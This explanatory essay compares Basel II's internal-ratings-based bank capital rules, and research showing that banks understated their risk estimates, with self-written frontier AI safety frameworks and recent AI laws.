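# Basel bank capital rules and company-written AI safety frameworks: what happens when firms measure their own risk

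## What did Basel II let banks measure for themselves, and what do AI companies measure for themselves now?

The Basel accords are international agreements on how much capital a bank must have. Capital is funding, mainly from the bank's owners, that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bank governors set up in 1975, writes the accords, and national authorities put them into law. The second accord, Basel II, appeared in 2004 and let large banks calculate their capital requirements from their own estimates of risk. In a frontier AI safety framework, an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and some governments now require such frameworks.

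In both banking and AI, the regulator knows less about the risk than the firm does. A bank has the borrower's accounts and payment history, and an AI company has the model, the people who trained it and the computing power to test it. But the firm also has a reason to underestimate the risk. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee, 2005) acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimise their capital, because holding less frees resources for profitable investment. For an AI company, finding that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold can mean expensive safeguards, a delayed launch or a halt to development. A regulator can avoid this conflict of interest by measuring the risk itself, probably crudely, or it can use the firm's better information and try to stop the firm from underestimating. Basel II took the second approach for bank loans.

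### From five fixed weights to banks' own estimates

Governments regulate bank capital because they protect banks from the consequences of failure. Deposit insurance, central bank support and the expectation of a bailout help prevent runs. But Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) explain in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that these protections also encourage banks to borrow more and take more risk than is good for society. A capital requirement makes a bank's owners put more of their own money at stake.

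A bank must hold capital equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. To calculate that total, the bank multiplies each asset by a percentage, called the risk weight, and adds up the results. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 100% therefore requires €8 million of capital. At a weight of 50% it requires €4 million, and at zero it requires none, so whoever sets the weight determines how much capital the bank must hold against the loan.

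Under the first accord, Basel I (1988), regulators set the risk weights. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, recalls that the whole agreement ran to 30 pages and had five weights, from zero to 100%. Each weight covered a broad class of assets, and a banker could work out a bank's capital ratio with pen and paper. But loans to solid and shaky companies fell into the same class. A bank looking for the most profit per euro of capital therefore had a reason to keep the shaky loans, which paid more interest, and move the solid ones off its books. During the 1990s banks increasingly exploited such gaps between the weights and the real risks, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage.

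An amendment in 1996 let banks use their own models for the first time, to calculate the capital they needed for trading positions, such as bonds and shares held for resale. The standard measure was value at risk (VaR), a loss on trading positions that a model predicts the bank will exceed on only a stated small share of days. Haldane and Madouros regard the amendment as the decisive step, more so than Basel II, because it blurred the line between a bank's commercial judgement of risk and the regulator's. In their phrase, the regime became "if not self-regulating, then self-calibrating".

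Basel II extended the idea to ordinary lending, and the rulebook grew to 347 pages. Banks could use one of two methods. Under the standardised approach, regulators still set the risk weights, which depend on ratings from credit-rating agencies. The Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, the part of the accord on minimum capital, assigns a weight of 20% to companies rated AA- or better, 50% to those rated A+ to A-, 100% to those rated BBB+ to BB- or unrated, and 150% to those rated below BB-.

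The alternative is the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), in which the bank's own estimates feed a formula that yields the risk weight. It comes in two versions for corporate loans:

- In the foundation version the bank estimates only the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower fails to repay within one year. Supervisors supply the other inputs. For an ordinary unsecured loan, for instance, they assume that a default costs the bank 45% of what the borrower owes.
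- In the advanced version the bank also estimates that percentage, the loss given default, and the exposure at default, which is the amount the borrower will owe when it fails, including credit lines it has yet to draw on.

For mortgages and other consumer lending there is no foundation version. A bank on the IRB approach must estimate all three.

Regulators had two reasons for letting banks measure their own risk. The first was accuracy. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006), the consolidated text of Basel II, lists "significantly more risk-sensitive capital requirements" as an aim, and weights that track risk leave less room for arbitrage. The second was to strengthen banks' risk management, which the Committee counted among the accord's main benefits. The Committee wanted to keep total capital in the system roughly level while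 using lower capital charges to encourage banks to move to the advanced methods.

Because the accord rewarded good measurement with lower capital requirements, a fall in a bank's requirement after it adopted IRB is hard to interpret. The bank might have measured its safe loans properly for the first time, or it might have skewed its estimates to look less risky, and an outsider who saw only the total could not tell which.

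The Committee set conditions on the use of IRB. A bank needed its supervisor's explicit approval and at least five years of data behind its default estimates, although supervisors could relax the data requirement during a three-year transition. The bank eventually had to extend IRB across the whole group, on a plan that was not "motivated by a desire" to minimise its capital charge. It could return to the standardised approach only in extraordinary circumstances. For the first few years, a floor tied to the 1988 rules also limited how far total capital requirements could fall.

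Checking the models was still a lot of work. According to Behn and colleagues, many banks run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters. The bank must keep recalibrating them all, and the supervisor must keep monitoring them. Only the largest banks found using their own models worth the cost.

### The formula, and what one estimate is worth

Basel II gave banks discretion over the inputs to the capital formula, but not over how much capital a given level of risk required. Regulators wrote the formula and fixed every constant in it, and banks "must always use the risk-weight functions provided in this Framework". The 2006 text describes IRB as a point on a continuum between purely regulatory measures and full reliance on banks' credit models, and the Committee declined to rely on those models fully.

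The formula uses the PD, which describes an ordinary year, to calculate how many such borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. It assumes that a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes, and that the value of those assets depends partly on the company's own luck and partly on the economy. The stronger the link to the economy, the more defaults cluster in bad years. The formula multiplies the bad-year default rate by the loss given default, then subtracts the loss the bank should expect in an average year, because banks are supposed to cover that out of interest income and provisions. Finally, it raises the charge for longer loans.

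In symbols, the capital K that a bank needs for each euro lent to a company is:

K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

Risk weight = 12.5 × K

LGD is the loss given default and M the maturity of the loan in years. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a point on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse. The 0.999 represents a one-in-a-thousand bad year. R measures how closely a borrower is tied to the economy; regulators derived it from their own data, and it runs from 24% for the safest companies down to 12% for the riskiest. The maturity term b equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)². Both R and b depend on the PD, so in the foundation version the bank affects the result only through its PD estimate. The 12.5 is the reciprocal of 8% and converts capital back into a risk weight.

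A bank lends €100 million to a large company with no credit rating. The loan has a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. Under the standardised approach, its risk weight is 100%, so the bank needs €8 million of capital.

Now suppose the bank uses IRB and puts the PD at 1%. The formula turns that into a default rate of about 14% in the terrible year. At a 45% loss per default, that comes to €6.31 million on €100 million of such lending. Subtracting €0.45 million of expected loss and multiplying by a maturity factor of about 1.26 gives €7.39 million. If the bank puts the PD at 0.5% instead, the bad-year default rate is just under 10% and the requirement falls to €5.57 million. These results match the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a copy of a table from the 2006 text, which also shows how the charge moves over a wider range:

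| Estimated PD | Risk weight | Capital on a €100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (the lowest PD the rules accept for a company) | 14.44% | €1.16 million |
| 0.10% | 29.65% | €2.37 million |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €5.57 million |
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €7.39 million |
| 1.30% | 100.95% | €8.08 million |
| 5.00% | 149.86% | €11.99 million |

Halving the estimate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the capital the bank must hold against the loan by a quarter. Among 200 similar companies, a PD of 1% implies two defaults in an average year and a PD of 0.5% implies one. Chance could easily produce either number, so a supervisor would need many years of data, or many more companies, to show that the lower estimate was wrong. Understating the PD also saves proportionally more capital on very safe borrowers, where defaults are rarest. Halving a PD from 2% to 1% cuts the capital requirement by about 20%, while halving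 it from 0.1% to 0.05% cuts it by about 34%.

In the advanced version, banks also estimate the loss given default. Required capital is directly proportional to that estimate, so a bank that estimated 30% instead of 45% would need a third less capital, whatever the probability of default.

These Basel II figures leave out a scaling factor of 1.06, which the Basel Committee applied to IRB results to keep overall capital from falling. With it, the two requirements become €7.83 million and €5.90 million. The Committee's *Application guidance* for the present rules assumes a loss of 40%, which lowers the two risk weights to 82.06% and 61.88%. Under the current framework, banks can still choose between standardised weights and supervisor-approved IRB, but Basel III added a floor under modelled results and a leverage ratio that ignores risk weights.

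The Committee expected banks' own estimates to be imperfect, and it chose the strict one-in-a-thousand standard partly to protect against errors in them. But it wrote of errors that "might inevitably occur", which differ from estimates that tend to be too low because banks benefit from low estimates. Behn and colleagues later concluded that this second problem occurred at German banks.

### What AI companies measure

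AI safety frameworks also tie consequences to measurements, but they have no common formula for getting from one to the other. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept of these frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025.

A company begins with a threat model, a plausible path by which an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. It then runs evaluations to see whether a model is near the threshold. Anthropic's biological tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, included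 trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of laboratory knowledge. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has promised to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and to add restrictions that keep users from exploiting the dangerous ability.

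The thresholds themselves are mostly verbal. In the versions METR compared, the three best-known companies drew their first line for weapons of mass destruction as follows:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2) set it at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at "meaningful" help that enables novices to create known threats, in comparison with the tools available in 2021.
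- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0) looked for help to actors with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale", against a baseline without generative AI.

All three definitions describe roughly the same danger, but a model could plausibly meet one and not another. None includes a number that would settle a dispute over what counts as significant, meaningful or severe. Microsoft openly defends qualitative thresholds, arguing that the science of measuring these risks is young and needs flexibility. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely much more on quantitative benchmarks. Companies also revise their frameworks often. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) already cites a 2026 edition of Anthropic's policy.

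Under these policies, a high reading can restrict a model's release or development. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards even during development. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. A weak test produces a low reading even if nobody falsifies a result, because evaluators may miss capabilities when they give the model too few tools, too little time or poor instructions.

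The company does nearly all of this work itself. It writes the threat models, chooses the thresholds and designs the tests, then decides whether the results show that a threshold has been crossed and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. All twelve frameworks mention some form of accountability, which may include a board or outside reviewers, and all twelve allow the company to amend them later.

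Mehta, one of the few writers to compare AI governance with Basel in detail, groups company scaling policies with the bank rules that protect individual institutions rather than the whole financial system. Both do focus on individual firms, but AI companies have much more discretion than IRB banks ever had. Basel II regulators defined the quantity that banks had to estimate, wrote the formula that converted it into a capital requirement and could refuse a bank permission to use its model. An AI company acting under its own framework chooses what to measure, where to set the threshold and what happens when it is crossed. The nearest banking equivalent would be a bank that also wrote its own risk-weight formula, which the Basel Committee never allowed for loans.

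### What the law adds

Three laws now limit this freedom to different degrees. According to Mehta's summary, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, explains how developers can meet those duties. For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do. This last condition stops a company from waiting until a model is dangerous before deciding what counts as dangerous. The company still decides where to set each tier.

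California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, specifies less. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers, but the statute does not set them. On this wording, a company must follow its own thresholds but can legally set them so high that they have no practical effect.

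New York's RAISE Act follows California in letting developers decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must publish their frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act also creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks.

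## Did banks bend their own risk models, and how do we know?

To tell whether a bank on IRB measured the risk of its loans more accurately or biased its estimates, researchers need two estimates of the same risk, one that affected the bank's capital and one that did not. Germany's gradual introduction of Basel II from 2007 produced such pairs by accident, and Behn and colleagues used them.

### Two estimates for one borrower

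Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 adopted IRB. These banks could not switch all their lending at once, because supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio separately, and the process could take up to five years. In the meantime, each bank had some corporate loans under IRB and others still under the standardised approach. It reported PDs for loans in both groups, since supervisors wanted to see how a model performed before approving it. But only the PDs in the IRB portfolios affected how much capital the bank needed.

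A company might borrow from two of these banks, with one loan in a portfolio that has moved to IRB and the other in a portfolio still waiting for approval. The two banks' PDs for the company should be about the same, because German loan contracts commonly put a borrower in default on all its loans once it defaults on any of them. Comparing estimates for the same company in the same year rules out the possibility that IRB portfolios simply contained safer companies.

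In the 2021 working paper, which the Journal of Finance published in 2022, the probabilities of default (PDs) used to set capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower than those that were not. For a loan with the median PD of 0.38%, closing that gap would raise the capital requirement from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09 per €100 lent.

Default records suggest that the gap arose because the IRB PDs were too low, rather than because the other PDs were too high. Between 2008 and 2012, the average PD on IRB loans was 1.8%, but 2.6% of them defaulted within a year. Loans still under the standardised approach had an average PD of 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The IRB estimates were too low in each of the five years, even during the recovery, when models built on past data would normally overestimate defaults.

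They were furthest off for the borrowers that banks rated safest, where the capital formula rewards a low PD most. Behn and colleagues sorted the IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD and recalculated the capital requirement with the default rate that each group went on to have:

| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100, using reported PD | Capital per €100, using actual default rate |
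|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised required capital on the unsecured part of the loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%, across all four groups. The "safest" group accounts for €24.4 billion of the increase. This estimate is rough, and the true shortfall may be smaller because the calculation treats default rates from a period that began with a recession as the correct ones. The 22 to 29% gap does not depend on that assumption.

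Interest rates suggest that the banks knew their estimated default probabilities were too low. They charged an average of 8.8% on IRB loans and 7.9% on other loans, and IRB loans also had higher rates when the researchers compared loans to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed its low estimates would have had little reason to charge extra. The German credit register does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them for a small part of the sample from repayment schedules and companies' total interest payments. Supervisors did not see the interest rates, so they could not have made this comparison.

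Banks with less capital also reported lower PDs than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year. The underestimation disappeared at the banks with the most capital. However, larger banks understated PDs less than smaller IRB banks did, even though they can spend the most on managing their risk weights. The researchers suggest that large banks may have had easier ways to save capital, for instance in their trading books or through inputs other than the PD.

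Comparing the two versions of IRB gives some support to that idea. Loans under the advanced version had lower risk weights than loans under the foundation version but lost more money. Banks underestimated PDs by more under the advanced version in 2008, but by more under the foundation version from 2010 to 2012. A bank that can choose its own loss estimate may have less need to adjust the PD, which a supervisor can check more easily. However, these comparisons are based on averages, and the corresponding regressions mostly gave insignificant results.

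### Nobody marked the old loans down

Behn and colleagues checked whether banks lowered the PDs on existing loans after approval, which would have been the simplest way to cheat. They found no significant change in PD when an existing lending relationship moved from the standardised approach to IRB.

Banks underestimated defaults more on IRB loans granted in the year after the reform than on IRB loans granted in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points by 2009 and about one percentage point by 2010. There was no such difference for loans under the standardised approach.

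If a bank lowers its PD for an old loan, the supervisor can see that it gave the same borrower a higher PD a few months earlier. A new loan often has no earlier figure to compare. Its PD also depends partly on soft information, such as the quality of the company's management or its position against competitors, and bank staff have to decide how much of the bad news to enter. If they leave some out, an approved model will produce a lower PD even though nobody has changed the model.

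Behn and colleagues therefore infer that the capital rules changed the behaviour behind the models' inputs. They liken this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. They found that the IRB models were slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. A supervisor who tested only whether riskier companies received higher PDs would therefore have found no problem, even though the PDs were too low overall.

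### The same pattern in syndicates and on trading desks

In the United States, banks often share a large loan (a syndicated loan), and regulators collect each bank's estimate of the loan's risk. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk on the same loan. The pattern held when they controlled for each bank's lasting characteristics, so consistent optimism at some banks cannot explain it. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque borrowers.

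Their earlier draft, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), estimates the size of the effect using 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. The PDs of low- and high-capital banks differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by 33%. Underestimation was greatest for apparently safe borrowers in the German data and for risky borrowers in the American data. These findings are compatible because a bank needs a bigger cut in the PD of a risky loan to save the same amount of capital.

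Plosser and Santos also found that the PDs of low-capital banks explained less of the interest margin on their loans than the PDs of high-capital banks did. The low-capital banks seem to have set their margins using information that their reported PDs left out. If they had merely been more relaxed about risk, their PDs should have explained their margins just as well.

Banks' estimates of trading risk can be tested sooner than their estimates of loan risk, because a loan may take years to go bad, while a VaR estimate can prove wrong the next day. At the 99% level, losses should exceed VaR on one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.63 days a quarter. This rate should hold however much risk the bank takes, since a riskier position should have a higher VaR. Too many breaches therefore mean the bank's VaR estimates were too low.

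Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted breaches at 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.09 a quarter in the calm years before 2007 and 1.52 during the financial crisis. The overall average of 0.54 looks like good modelling only because it combines calm and crisis periods. According to the accepted manuscript, a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity ratio led to 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, about twice the overall average. The relationship was much stronger when the whole banking system was under stress.

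A crisis can reduce a bank's equity and make its risk models less accurate at the same time, even if the bank isn't trying to save capital. To separate this explanation from deliberate underestimation, Begley and colleagues used a jump in Basel's penalties. Regulators count a bank's breaches over the past year. If there are four or fewer, they set the capital charge at three times the bank's VaR. The multiplier starts to rise at the fifth breach and reaches four at the tenth, and a bank with five or more also has to show that its model is sound. A bank with three or fewer breaches in the past three quarters can expect to finish the year with fewer than five, so it has good reason to avoid low estimates. That incentive is weaker for a bank with four to eight, which will probably finish with at least five anyway.

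Banks in the careful group averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 in the other group. This difference could arise because banks with many recent breaches simply have bad models. Begley and colleagues answer that model quality should not change abruptly between three breaches and four, and the difference was still about two breaches when they kept only banks near that threshold. The test makes the capital-saving explanation more likely, but the group above the threshold has only 24 observations, too few for the exact numbers to be reliable.

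### JPMorgan's new VaR model

These studies infer motives from numbers, but US Senate investigators examining JPMorgan Chase had the bank's emails. Senator Carl Levin summarised their findings in a letter to the bank regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose payouts depend on the creditworthiness of companies. In the summer of 2011, a senior manager there asked the office's quantitative analyst for a VaR model that would give lower results. That December, when the bank's leadership was demanding lower risk-weighted assets, the same manager estimated that changing the models could reduce the total by $7 billion, compared with only $2 billion from changing the positions.

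In January 2012 the office exceeded both its own VaR limit and the limit for the entire bank, four days in a row. Staff rushed the new model through internal approval instead of reducing the positions, although reviewers still had open questions about it. On its first day the model cut the portfolio's VaR by 50%. Over the first three months of the year the portfolio tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value. The office had no further breaches under the new model, though it would have had more under the old one. JPMorgan restored the old model in May. The losses eventually exceeded $6.2 billion.

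The staff thought their old model overstated the risk because it predicted that losses would exceed VaR on about five days in a hundred, and that had not happened once in the previous year. The new model also contained spreadsheet errors, which seem to have been accidental. But the office had set out to get a lower number, and people tend not to look hard for mistakes in a result they wanted. Another of the bank's models estimated at the end of February that the loss in a very bad year would be $6.3 billion, but a senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage".

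### How much could be innocent?

Banks can disagree about a loan's risk without manipulating their models. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, examined the estimates that nine large American banks gave for 659 shared loans. Estimates of the probability of default varied a lot from loan to loan, but only three banks were consistently above or below the median bank. The banks differed far more in their estimates of loss given default. The lowest bank was about 13 percentage points below the median and the highest about 17 above, so for identical loans the most cautious bank would have needed twice as much capital as the least cautious.

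Firestone and Rezende think that at least some of the difference between banks' loss estimates is legitimate. Banks have much less data on losses after default than on defaults, and they differ in how well they recover money from failing borrowers, so the true loss on the same loan may vary between them. Banks with low loss estimates were no more likely than the others to have low estimates of the probability of default, though a bank trying to cut its capital requirement in every way it could would presumably have lowered both. And none of the nine banks was yet using its estimates to set its capital, although all of them were preparing to.

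That is a good reason not to treat every difference between banks as gaming. But it does less to explain why estimates fall when a bank is short of capital, because differences in data or debt collection should not vary with a bank's capital ratio. Firestone and Rezende did not test for a link between estimates and capital shortfalls.

A better innocent explanation for the German results is the winner's curse. Suppose several banks make honest errors in assessing a company, and the most optimistic one offers the best terms and wins the loan. Only that bank's PD enters the register, so PDs on new loans will be too low even if no bank lowered its estimates deliberately. This fits the finding that the problem came with new lending. But a bank that won business through optimism should have charged lower interest rates, and the IRB loans carried higher ones. Behn and colleagues accept that the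 effect may have contributed.

They also considered whether rigid rules caused the failure by stopping banks from updating their approved models, but risk weights strayed further from losses under the advanced version, which gave banks more freedom. On balance, the evidence that incentives lowered the estimates is strong, because the link with bank capital appears in different countries and for both loans and trading. It is less clear how much of this was deliberate. The best evidence on that is the German interest rates, which are estimates for a small part of the sample.

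### What inspectors can see

German supervisors approved the models and required banks to validate them every year, but the estimated default probabilities were still too low. Supervisors missed this partly because they assessed one model at a time, with relatively few defaults to judge it by, while Behn and colleagues could pool data from 45 banks over five years.

Regulators did find problems when they looked more closely. After JPMorgan's losses, its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, examined how the bank built its VaR models and found 40 in use that the bank's own validation group had rejected. In 2013 the European Central Bank reviewed the assets of 25 German banks, which then had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on corporate loans. The increases tended to be larger at banks with a higher share of IRB lending. In 2017 the central bank launched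 its Targeted Review of Internal Models, which involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff.

Outside benchmarks also seem to help. German banks underestimated risk less for the few companies with an agency credit rating, and American banks did so mainly for private companies, about which outsiders know less. Firestone and Rezende suggest that banks agree more on PDs than on losses partly because rating agencies publish figures on default.

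Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors, or even models built by supervisors, would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those as well. Their data cannot show whether they are right about this, but do show that approval followed by annual validation was not enough between 2008 and 2012, before the European Central Bank began its model review.

A further difficulty arises even if inspection is free and finds everything. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) studies a bank that can build several risk models and show its regulator only some of them. The regulator decides whether the bank may make an investment, and can choose how hard to search for the models the bank has kept back.

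In their example, the bank owes $1 and wants to put $1 into a project. There are four equally likely states of the world. Some bad projects still benefit the bank's owners, because creditors bear part of the loss if the project fails:

| State | Net value of the project to everyone | Net value to the bank's owners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| 2 | −$0.20 | +$0.22 |
| 3 | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
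| 4 | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |

The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the exact state, or a crude one that shows only whether it is state 1. If the regulator sees everything, it will allow the project only in state 4 when the bank has the detailed model. When the bank has only the crude model, the regulator will allow the project in states 2, 3 and 4, because their average value is positive. The owners do better under the crude model, so the bank builds only that one. It then invests in state 3 by mistake, which hurts both the owners and the creditors.

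Now suppose the regulator promises not to look for a second model. The bank shows the regulator the crude model, uses the detailed one in private, and does not invest in state 3. The project's expected value to everyone rises from $0.05 to $0.10. The regulator gets a better result by knowing less than the bank, although the bank still makes the bad investment in state 2.

If the bank owes only $0.80, however, its owners have less to gain from gambling with creditors' money, and the bank builds the detailed model even under full monitoring. The regulator can then limit investment to state 4, for an expected value of $0.15. More generally, Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring works best when the bank gains a great deal from good information, since it will produce the information anyway, or when it gains so little that almost no amount of privacy would persuade it to produce any. Between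 these extremes, the regulator should monitor less.

In this theory, the bank chooses which models to build and which to show its supervisor, but it never falsifies a result. A supervisor who checked every submitted model for errors would therefore find none.

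## Was Haldane right that simple rules would work better?

If supervisors cannot reliably catch banks that underestimate their risk, regulators could stop using banks' estimates altogether. Haldane and Madouros recommended this in 2012, partly because banks could game the models. They also expected the models to fail even if every bank used them in good faith, because there is too little data on financial crises to estimate the models' many parameters.

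### Why a crude rule can beat a detailed model

Haldane and Madouros argue that simple rules of thumb do well under uncertainty, which in economics means that nobody knows the probabilities. They give the example of a dog catching a frisbee. The dog runs at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant, and ignores the wind and spin that a physicist would have to model. Systemic banking crises are uncertain in this sense, since they may happen only once or twice a century.

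Detailed models go wrong here because of overfitting. Any set of data contains both a real pattern and noise, and a model with many parameters can follow the noise so closely that it predicts new cases badly. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a follow-up by researchers at the Bank of England and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, illustrate this with curves fitted to 30 noisy temperature readings from London. A curve with 11 parameters fits the readings very closely, but a curve with three does better at predicting the whole year. The true pattern has four, so both curves are wrong. They break the error down as follows:

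prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between a model's average estimate and the truth, and variance is how much its estimates change from one sample to the next. A simple rule usually has more bias and less variance, which is a good tradeoff when data are scarce.

Haldane and Madouros estimated that a large bank's lending and trading models could easily contain several million parameters. The lending models typically drew on 20 to 30 years of data, barely one crisis cycle, and the trading models might use less than five. In one experiment, they generated artificial share prices from a known process and tested how well different models forecast the size of price fluctuations. With less than about two years of data, a simple model forecast better than a model of the same form as that process. The correct model did better only with more than 400 years of daily prices.

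They also thought complex rules made banks and supervisors behave worse. Thousands of adjustable numbers give a bank "near-limitless scope for arbitrage". Just as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary treatment, supervisors with a long rulebook may tick off many small risks and miss the one that could bring down the bank.

### What predicted failure in the financial crisis

To test the argument, Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. On average, their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a difference significant at the 1% level. Their risk-weighted capital ratios had not been significantly different. In a regression that included both ratios, only the leverage ratio helped predict failure.

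In the same paper, Haldane and Madouros report a contrary result for about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure, and the leverage ratio on its own was not. They offer two explanations. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio would reflect. Alternatively, risk weights may work better for small banks with simple businesses.

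Their regression results fit the idea that risky assets were the problem. Among American banks with the same risk-weighted ratio, those with higher leverage ratios failed more often. These banks must have held assets with higher risk weights on average, so the weights reflected real differences in risk.

Haldane and Madouros also tested whether simple predictors could beat complex ones even among small banks. They estimated a model with five standard indicators of a bank's health on random samples, then used it to predict failures among the other banks. With samples of 100 banks, the model did worse than any single indicator, and even worse than assuming the same failure rate for every bank. With 1,000 banks, it still did worse than a single measure of liquidity. This is good evidence of overfitting, but it doesn't explain why the leverage ratio did badly in America.

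Aikman and colleagues extended the large-bank test to 116 banks in 25 countries and found that the leverage ratio again did less well for the American ones. All the banks were large, so the simplicity of small banks' businesses cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that American banks were already subject to a leverage rule, since Goodhart's law suggests that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

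This weakens the main test too. Most large banks outside the United States had no leverage requirement in 2006, but they had spent years managing their risk-weighted ratios to satisfy regulators. Haldane and Madouros were therefore comparing a measure that few banks had reason to manipulate with one that nearly all had reason to manipulate. A leverage ratio that predicted failure well in 2006 might predict it less well once regulators enforced a minimum.

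Even in 2006, the leverage ratio was an imperfect guide to which banks would fail. In the larger sample, the best cut-off, which Aikman and colleagues chose with hindsight, was 4.15%. It would have caught 74% of the banks that failed but wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors. It would have caught UBS, which had a ratio of only 1.7% and needed Swiss state support, but missed Wachovia, an American bank with large holdings of subprime mortgages and a ratio of 5.6%.

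### The test could not judge internal models

Haldane and Madouros say the large banks in their sample probably used complex internal models to calculate capital. In 2006, banks did so only for trading positions. As Aikman and colleagues point out, the capital ratios for that year were still calculated under Basel I. The large-bank test therefore compared one simple rule with another. Its result is evidence against regulators' old fixed weights, but it cannot show whether banks' own estimates under IRB would have done better or worse.

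Aikman and colleagues used a simulation to study IRB instead. They took default rates on corporate bonds from 1920 to 2011 and drew ten-year blocks at random to create 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 years long. A model bank held loans like those of the big British banks. Under IRB, it estimated each PD from the previous five years of defaults, the minimum Basel II allowed. The IRB formula should let losses exceed capital in only 0.1% of years.

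| Borrower's credit rating | IRB | Basel I | Basel II standardised approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| BBB | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| BB | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| CCC to C | 6.4% | 30% | 18.7% |
| Whole portfolio | 1% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of simulated years in which losses exceeded required capital*

Under IRB, losses on the whole portfolio exceeded capital ten times as often as the formula intended. After several calm years, the last crisis drops out of the five-year window, so the estimated PDs fall and the bank is allowed to hold less capital just before it needs more. The standardised approach did better even after the researchers scaled its weights down to match IRB's average capital requirement, which was about two-thirds that of the simpler methods. IRB's lower average requirement therefore doesn't explain the whole difference. IRB did best only for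 the riskiest borrowers, for which it required two to three times as much capital as the alternatives.

Two fairly simple changes fixed most of the problem. With about 20 years of data instead of five, IRB roughly met its 0.1% target. A floor under each estimated probability of default, set at half the historical average, eliminated the shortfalls for all borrowers rated B or better, generally with less capital than the standardised approach required. These results support limiting models more than abolishing them.

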